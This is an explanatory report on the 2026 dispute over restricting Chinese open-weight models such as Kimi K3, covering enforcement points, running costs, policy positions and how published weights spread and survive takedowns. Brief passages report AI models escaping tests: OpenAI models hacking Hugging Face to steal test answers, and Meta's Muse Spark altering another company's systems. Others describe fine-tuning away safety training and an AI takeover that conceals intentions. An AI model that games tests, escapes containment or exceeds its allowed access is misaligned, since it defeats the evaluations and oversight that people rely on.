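# Restricting Open-Weight AI Models: Enforcement, Training Costs and Deployment Costs

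## Open-weight models and the 2026 dispute over banning them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download them, run the model and change it. Meta helped popularize the practice for language models when it released Llama in 2023. By 2026 the largest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. In July of that year the Beijing firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems. Within days the press reported that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. Critics replied that nobody could enforce one. By early December there were several narrower measures but still no general ban.

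### What a downloader has that a customer lacks

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict text and then produce it. The weights stay fixed after training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means doing arithmetic with the weights on the text a user supplies. Anyone with the weights, enough hardware and some free software can run the model without the developer's help.

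A customer of a closed model never receives its weights. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models, GPT and Claude, on servers that they control or approve. The customer sends text through an app or a programming interface (API) and gets text back. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or retire the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of those powers over anyone who runs a private copy. That person can use the model unmonitored, fine-tune it (train it a little further) to change its behavior at a small fraction of the original cost, and pass the altered version on under another name. Fine-tuning can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the price of doing this to a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities at a few thousand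 dollars of computing. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against prohibition, accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Only those who hold the weights have these freedoms, though, and many users of open-weight models instead rent access from a company that holds them. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that it uses a few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Such a business can switch providers more easily than any customer of a closed model can, but another company's servers still handle its requests.

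Politicians and journalists often call these models "open source", which is misleading. Open-source software comes as code that a programmer can read, check and rebuild. Weights cannot be read in that way, and a developer can publish them without disclosing the data and methods that produced them. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. Researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process a developer must disclose to call a model "open source".

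### Five points where a rule could act

Kimi K3 shows the usual path from training to use. Moonshot trained the model on its own or rented chips, then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, an American site where anyone could download them. Companies that run models for paying customers did so at once. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers on the day of the upload. The American chipmaker NVIDIA also put up a trial version.

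Moonshot had a commercial reason to welcome other companies running K3. Three days after announcing the model, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that when a developer is short of chips, open weights let other companies run its model in their own data centres.

The businesses and individuals at the end of the path sometimes use the model without knowing it. AsiaOne's Reuters story gives several examples from earlier Chinese releases. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a programmer using Cursor may be using a Chinese model that Anysphere has modified and renamed. DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi. Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and runs it entirely on its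 own infrastructure.

A government could intervene at any of five points along this path, and people have used the word "ban" for nearly all of them.

| Where the rule acts | Who has to obey it | What a ban would mean there |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, chip sellers, data centres | No chips for building the model, or no use of rivals' models to teach it |
| Release | The developer | No publication of the weights, or none before a safety test |
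| Hosting | Sites that store weights; companies that run models for customers | No download page, or no paid access |
| Commercial use | Businesses | No product or company system that contains the model |
| Private use | Anyone with a copy | No running of the weights, even on one's own machine |

Rules lower in the table apply to more people, and compliance is harder to check. Few organisations can train a model of K3's size, and a company that sells access to one has to advertise, but a private copy can run on a private server without any advertising to reveal it. A rule at one point also doesn't by itself restrict activity at the others. For instance, a hosting ban would remove K3 from American marketplaces but wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

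### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, and was the largest open-weight model at its release. Its design divides most of the network into 896 blocks, called "experts", and selects 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports that 104 billion parameters, just under 4% of the total, are active for each token.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and the model card both list 104 billion active parameters, but two press articles give 50 billion. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that figure before the weights were released, and Leung (2026) repeated it afterward in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The difference matters for cost because the arithmetic needed per token rises with the number of active parameters.

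Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may use different experts and all of them have to be ready. Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits each. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the network keep higher precision. A good laptop has perhaps a fiftieth of the memory required. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold the model, at roughly 195 gigabytes per chip, and Dell lists one such machine as compatible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) launch post recommends linked systems of 64 or more chips for serving many customers efficiently.

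At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, with a discount to $0.30 for input that its servers had recently processed. Most of the seven early providers on OpenRouter charged the same $3 and $15. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts K3's cost at $0.95 per task on a standard set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its two strongest rivals.

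The licence has also caused confusion. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* and NVIDIA both call it a modified MIT licence, after a short and very permissive software licence. That description fits the earlier Kimi K2, but the "Kimi K3 License" on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page is stricter. Anyone may use, alter, pass on or sell the model. But a company that sells access to models, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Moonshot therefore keeps some legal control over large hosts, but very little over a company that runs K3 for its own staff.

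Moonshot conceded at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall ability. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, estimated that the lag behind the leading closed models had shrunk from six to nine months, a figure that was debated, to about three to five months.

### From July to December 2026

Officials in Washington were already uneasy before K3 appeared. In April two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed organisations without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing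 (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 20 July the news site Axios reported that the launch had revived earlier efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. Lambert's essay quotes the options that officials had considered the year before: putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models, and issuing an executive order that would allow US companies to host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for a breach. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft rules that used its powers over supply chains.

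Press accounts differed on whether this amounted to a ban. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, wrote in the Chinese state-run *Global Times* that the administration could move to ban the models. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, concluded from the same Axios report that officials preferred warnings, procurement limits and regulatory pressure. Both readings are fair, since the options ranged from a nonbinding advisory to a listing that, according to Axios's source, would effectively cut off American access. On the same day, Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

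Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Judging from the launch materials, Lambert thought that covert distillation could have contributed only a relatively small part of K3's ability. Moonshot had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders had little evidence to settle the matter.

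The industry letter appeared on 24 July. Its first signatories were Nvidia and 24 other companies, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, which does sell such access, had signed by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. The full list also includes Google, Amazon and Meta. DoorDash signed while the House committees were looking into its use of Kimi.

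Anthropic did not sign, but it published its own position on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he instead wanted export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. In the table's terms, these are rules on training and release.

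In the autumn the government took several actions, most of them narrow. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, and a bill to promote American open models advanced in Congress. Zhou (2026) observed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A few days later the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's technology off the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Such an order is comparatively easy to apply because it covers only the government's own systems. Even so, Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

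Private businesses could still use the models, and they did. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were all Chinese. On 20 November Reuters reported that the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Part of the reasoning was that disclosure would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Reuters also reported that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

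The House committees published their findings that day. They compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid billions to remove from American networks, and argued that models would be harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. By then K3 was no longer the release that worried them most. In September an American AI developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and the US standards institute NIST identified it as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, but the listing had not kept the model's weights from the public.

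Later in November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, including an Alibaba subsidiary. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. The measure targeted the supply of hardware for training and running models and did not restrict published weights. As of early December no executive order had banned Chinese open-weight models, and an American with the right hardware could still download and run K3.

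The remaining questions are whether a government can enforce a restriction on open weights, if so at which of the five points, and how the costs of training a model and running it for all its users affect the answer. If training a near-frontier model is cheap, other developers can soon replace any model a government suppresses. But most users will depend on a limited number of hosts that a government can find if running such a model is expensive.

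## Three positions on restricting open weights

Hardly anyone in the 2026 dispute publicly asked for a ban on all open-weight models. In August the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody had admitted to leading the side that wanted one. Even most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. The disagreement is over whether a government could keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading, and whether it should try.

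Some people think any national restriction would fail and that attempting one would do harm. Others think a government can restrict the most dangerous models well enough to be worth the effort, even if some copies still circulate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would leave harmless weights unrestricted and control chips, distillation and dangerous capabilities.

### The case that a ban would fail

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build the open Olmo models at the institute Ai2, argued against restrictions several times in 2026 in his newsletter, Interconnects. His argument starts from the fact that weights are a file, which can be copied. In his July essay on Kimi K3, he wrote that "you cannot effectively ban digital products", least of all from people who mean harm. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng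 making the same point, and disputes it. Peng argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

Even if the US government could remove every copy of open models from the United States, foreign developers would keep publishing new models. In the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China's AI industry would stay committed to open source and to spreading the technology globally. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. He thinks the Chinese government follows the risks closely, and he inferred that it did not see serious danger in current models. Days later Alibaba announced that it would publish a model of 2.4 trillion parameters, although it had usually kept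 its largest models behind an API. According to Lambert, a bad actor anywhere can very easily get a model as long as China permits it. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and in July he saw no sign that one was close.

Suppressing developers one at a time wouldn't help either, because others can do the same work. Lambert writes that "training AI models is not magic." He had not yet seen the number of groups able to build strong models fall as the necessary investment rose. Moonshot, for example, had raised far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert suspects that such groups have kept up partly because catching up costs less than advancing the frontier, in which case they can probably continue to do so.

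The final step in Lambert's argument is that American companies would comply with a ban but attackers would not. Defenders in the US would then have closed models whose guardrails limit cybersecurity tasks, while people abroad used unrestricted Chinese models to probe American systems. Lambert also worries that a heavy-handed rule might persuade much of the world that it no longer needed to prepare, when the rule had only slightly delayed the same abilities.

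A restriction that fails might still do harm. In June, Lambert and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argued in Interconnects' op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that it would do a great deal. They treat open weights as the latest form of open-source software, which students learn from for free and which has repeatedly helped small companies get around a dominant one, as Linux did with Windows. Startups that cannot afford Anthropic's or OpenAI's prices now rely on open models, many of them Chinese. If the US restricted open models, Lambert and Xu expect that other countries would still want what these models offer and would get it from China. Lambert had written in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that a country with a general ban would lose its influence over the technology immediately and probably permanently.

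David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to safety approvals on similar grounds. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets his comments on K3 as a warning that the US would be imposing approval requirements that Beijing will never adopt. However, Sacks accepts "targeted" measures against particular risks.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, agrees that no single country can contain copying, but argues that if a government closes the legal route without offering an alternative, people will move to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody can audit them. His evidence comes from chip smuggling and unauthorised AI use at work. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey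 of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. These cases show that people evade similar restrictions, but not how many would evade one on open weights.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that restrictions would push countries without the means to train their own models back toward renting access from foreign companies, an effect the American debate mostly overlooks. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. A country that can't train its own model can still download an open-weight one and adapt it to local needs.

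He still favours some government action. He would build safeguards into the computing hardware, using chips that can attest to what they are running and limiting jobs without that attestation. An international body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the system. Where a government does restrict models, he thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users under observation.

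Lambert also makes concessions. In April he granted that the potential for cyber abuse might make it morally grey to publish a sufficiently capable model. In July he wrote that releasing the weights of a model more capable than any other, as Claude Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, would pose serious risks. He therefore welcomes the lag between closed and open models, which gives defenders some months of warning. But he thinks people exaggerate the safety of closed models. Outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a very small group.

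He himself suggests that, in the short term, an American company publish a model as capable as the Chinese ones, which would make open weights look less like a Chinese problem. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer American open models a national priority, because otherwise the US will cede the worldwide ecosystem to China.

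### The case that imperfect enforcement is enough

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea". He wants the government to test them before release, as it does closed ones, and to outlaw those that fail.

MacCarthy first points to an inconsistency in the Trump administration's voluntary programme for reviewing new models, which apparently left out open-weight ones, at least as of August. Yet Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's misconfiguration, and had altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting it skip the tests on those grounds.

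A review is ineffective unless failing it has consequences, so MacCarthy accepts that the government must find some way to restrict a dangerous open model. He does not think this is hopeless, because people have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Some determined offenders also evade laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, but governments keep those laws anyway. He expects that outlawed weights would move into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, and that most companies and ordinary users would not seek them out.

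Commercial use is the easiest use to restrict. A government could allow downloads but forbid businesses to host an unapproved model or build it into their products. Most established companies would probably comply, since they have contracts and reputations to protect and can buy a substitute. The rule would not reach private copies, but it could still achieve its aim if it made a dangerous model harder to find or shut its developer out of the American market. The survival of some copies therefore does not refute this position.

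MacCarthy thinks the serious gap is abroad, among hosts and users outside American jurisdiction, and would close it by cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons. The two countries already cooperate against child pornography networks and scam centres. He thinks Washington would bargain from a stronger position if every model, open or closed, had to pass American safety tests before entering the American market, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage.

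A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterward, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave them out. Gomes instead uses the same fact to argue that a rule about who may publish weights doesn't fix this deeper weakness. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. MacCarthy's reply still leaves a difficulty, because if users will remove the safeguards, a useful test has to measure what the model can do without them.

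Other writers focus less on enforcement after release because they want to keep dangerous weights from being published at all. Zvi Mowshowitz titles a section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". His reason is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He accepts that people may reasonably disagree about how capable a model has to be before this matters, but he thinks that past that level, a law cannot both let anyone upload any model and prevent catastrophes.

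Mowshowitz also responds to people who defend open weights in the name of freedom. He argues that once everyone has very capable, unrestricted models, a government that wants to prevent disasters has to watch what everyone does with them. He expects some degree of mass surveillance at best and authoritarian rule at worst, so he thinks people would be freer if the model had never been published. A developer could still let researchers study a model's internals without posting the weights online, though the weights might leak.

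Mowshowitz quotes two policy writers who think governments would have the will to restrict open-weight models. Anton Leicht describes the industry's open letter as pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist, but adds that states will not tolerate the open release of models that pose certain risks. Dave Kasten says the American security establishment will never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a nation-state. He thinks the only questions are whether and when open-weight models will make such threats possible.

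These writers fear biological attacks most. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a set of policy options from July 2026, argues that a lack of expertise has held back would-be bioterrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to weaponise anthrax in 1993, but it used the wrong strain. The author fears that an unmonitored open model could now supply the missing expertise. Most of the proposed interventions would apply only if the government found the risk unacceptable, for example after standardised tests, and the author hopes better safeguards will make them unnecessary.

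Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He weighed this against the benefits of open weights for safety research and did not treat the estimate as decisive.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* responds to the industry letter's claim that open models also help defenders by arguing that attackers generally have the advantage. For example, it says a model might speed up work on a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has not called for a ban in his research on the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which he co-wrote, grants that open-weight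 models offer "unique advantages" as well as risks. It sets out 16 technical problems and asks for more openness about research methods and evaluations.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposed a tiered review in March, in which evaluators would ask whether a developer could safely publish a model of a given ability under the conditions at the time. Agencies that deal with chemical weapons and cyber defence would supply intelligence about those conditions. A model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable later, once defences had improved.

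### The case for controlling chips, distillation and dangerous capabilities

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He describes two fears and argues that a ban on American business use would address neither.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Whether a model's weights are published has no bearing on this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks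 open weights may carry more of this second kind of risk than closed ones, for reasons much like Mowshowitz's, but he agrees with Lambert that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He wants the US to act before a dangerous model exists, or at least before its developer releases it. He says the US should refuse to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and should crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips and, he argues, cannot build more powerful models than America's without foreign chips. Export controls would also make it harder to train models that American law cannot otherwise restrict.

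Distillation weakens those controls because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. He therefore wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, whether or not the resulting model has open weights.

Finally, Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. According to Axios, Anthropic had already proposed in June letting the government block frontier models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons,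 because preventing them is in China's interest too.

Unlike the signatories of the industry letter, Amodei doesn't assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that it would help attackers more in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign takes years. He would use tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer.

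Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks these measures amount to a ban. The headline of his reply, Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He finds it hard to accept a complaint about distillation from Anthropic, which built a library of pirated books and paid a large settlement over it. He also doubts the charge against Moonshot. Several people told him they did not see how K3 could be a distillation of Claude Fable 5, which had been out only a short while and had been unavailable for part of that time. He argues that open models may become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and that American restrictions would guarantee that the world builds on another country's models.

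Lambert had made a more specific version of this objection two weeks before Amodei's statement. He thought punishing the Chinese developers over distillation would in effect ban their models in the US, even if their existing models stayed online, because companies that build on open models count on a steady supply of better ones. In his view, it would also protect Anthropic's sales. Lambert argued that if Anthropic's models are as dangerous as it says, the company should be able to secure its own API before asking for government help.

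Critics are similarly suspicious of the testing proposal. Alexander called Anthropic's support for harmless open weights ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If nearly every strong model will soon count as dangerous, support for harmless models protects few strong ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics see regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the largest companies in the name of safety.

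Amodei can answer that his tests would also bind Anthropic, and that protection from competition has never been his goal. That is fair, but the same tests could still affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add monitoring, limit who has access and try again. Amodei himself argues that open weights are risky because these remedies are mostly unavailable. A common standard could therefore allow a model to be offered as a paid service but not as a download. Supporters would consider this the correct outcome, while Masnick would presumably see it as evidence for his argument.

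### Waiting for the first serious harm

Alexander expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run but would not try to ban them now, because he thinks governments rarely do much to prevent a disaster and tend to overreact after one. He concludes that an advocate with limited influence should press for early action only where acting after the first disaster would be too late.

He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking does not meet it, because if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, the public will panic and the government will ban the models long before the internet collapses.

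Bioterrorism is the harder case. Alexander is reassured that past attacks by non-state groups killed a median of zero people. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack would kill a few people and prompt the crackdown.

He concedes that this warning may never come. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between AI giving attackers a little help and AI helping them cause a catastrophe. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention in any case. Mowshowitz is less confident. The Center for AI Safety recounts that in July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Mowshowitz thinks the response to that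 attack made it more likely that people will not react seriously until somebody gets badly hurt.

Another weakness of Alexander's plan is that a government cannot recall the copies already in circulation when it bans a model after an attack. It could at most limit further downloads and stop the release of stronger models. That may be enough for hacking, since defenders can patch their systems and will have better models than the attackers. It is much less reassuring for a model that can already help someone make a pandemic virus.

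Alexander accepts this risk because he sees open weights as the only way for a person to truly own an AI rather than use one on a company's terms. He compares the two situations to being a free yeoman and being a corporate serf. He also thinks the supporters of open weights are too strong and too sincere for a preemptive campaign to beat.

### Where the positions part

The writers disagree mainly about which copies matter, and less about whether copies can be reached. Lambert is concerned with determined attackers, who need only one surviving file. MacCarthy is concerned with the much larger number of people who will use whatever is easy to find. Both could be right about their own group. A restriction might then sharply reduce ordinary use but barely affect the people it was meant to stop. Acting before release, as Amodei and Mowshowitz propose, avoids most of this problem but depends on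 governments that can control the developer. Axios notes that American regulators have no direct control over a release by a Chinese laboratory.

Commentators also disagree about what the law permits. MacCarthy hopes that Congress will make safety reviews permanent and mandatory. Mowshowitz thinks that the White House already has the tools for a de facto ban if it wants one, and points to the export controls that temporarily shut down Fable 5. Gomes identifies a gap in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Stripping out a model's safeguards takes almost no computing, so it falls far below any such threshold.

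Lambert and Gomes are allies but disagree about who can train strong models. Lambert says that many groups can, while Gomes stresses that most countries cannot, because the US has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. They can still reach the same conclusion about a ban, since one willing publisher is enough to supply everybody. Amodei's plan, by contrast, needs training to remain expensive. If developers can build models with dangerous abilities using few chips and no distillation, his two main controls lose most of their effect.

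The cost of running a model also supports arguments in more than one camp. Lambert argued in April that far fewer people could afford the hardware for a Mythos-sized model than could download it, and he saw this as a reason not to panic. The same point supports MacCarthy's position, because an attacker who has to rent servers must deal with a company that the law can reach. Gomes gives reasons to doubt that running a model will stay this expensive. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and compressed versions of smaller models already run on consumer hardware.

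Lambert expects a restriction that worked only in part to cause a slight delay. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. A few more months would help if people used them to fix software, but would help little if the restriction led them to relax, as Lambert fears. The value of a delay also depends on what one expects AI to become. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, suspects that most people who discuss open weights do not really share the AI companies' expectations and so do not foresee grave biological risks. He adds that nobody knows whether they are right.

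## What happens to weights after they are published

A published model is a set of ordinary files that send nothing back to the developer. Someone would have to find every copy to withdraw the model completely, but stopping most people from using it is much easier.

### How copies spread

The first copies are plain downloads. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and fit on an ordinary external hard drive, so even a model of that size is easy to store, though harder to run. Some people re-upload the files under their own accounts or on other sites. These mirrors are identical to the original, so a site that has the original's digital fingerprint can recognise them automatically.

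Later copies are harder to spot. Volunteers compress popular models by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at four bits, which many laptops can hold. Most of K3 is already stored at four bits, so compression shrinks it less. Other people fine-tune a model or merge it with another one. All of these changes alter the file, so its fingerprint no longer matches the original's, and a copy with a new name won't turn up in a search for the original title.

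People can also share weights without a website. In a peer-to-peer system such as BitTorrent, each downloader sends pieces of the file to others, and the file stays available as long as the machines online together hold every piece.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys only language models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, Hugging Face users published about 3,500 of these, and about 8,200 compressed re-uploads followed, or 2.4 for each original. Alibaba's Qwen was one of the main models that users altered, and the survey's percentages imply that altered versions of Qwen filled between 3,700 and 3,800 download pages. That estimate excludes Qwen descendants with their safety training intact. On 11 January 2026, Qwen accounted for 96 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, according to figures in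 *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Only 24% of the people who altered models also repackaged them, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinated. When a developer or host deletes an altered model, the repackaged versions therefore remain on other accounts and sometimes on other sites. 10a Labs concludes that the models persist whatever happens to the original page. But its data also suggest that this persistence depends partly on a few accounts. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed re-uploads, and one of them, with about 900, had disappeared from Hugging Face by the time the survey came out.

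### What removal has achieved

Takedown notices do little once a file is circulating, as Meta found in 2023. That February it began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that carried the files, but the torrent stayed available, and hobbyists were soon running the model at home. More than 61,000 people commented on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for these hobbyists named after the model, between 10 March 2023 and January 2025, according to *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026). Meta offered the successor, Llama 2, for public download in July 2023, so the effect a longer campaign against the leak would have had is unknown.

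Researchers have studied removal more systematically for image models, which are much smaller files. In 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing them, banned deepfake content of real people. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), users organised to archive more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes the same migration and concludes that models released into an open ecosystem "cannot be fully recalled".

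In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined eight sites and found about 24,000 image models advertised for purposes that the major sites prohibit or restrict, most of them sexual. About 41% of the models (9,760) were copies that one site had taken from another, and a single archive listed 8,318 of these. Of the archive's copies, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available to anyone.

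The 12% is the share of the archive's models that Civitai had removed, not the share of removed models that survived somewhere. The latter would be a better test of survival, and it could be far higher or lower. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed a 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026 and found that 63% of the models its users shared had lost their original page at least once and were still downloadable. That figure isn't a reliable survival rate either, because people seldom share dead links, so a sample of shared models will overstate how well models survive.

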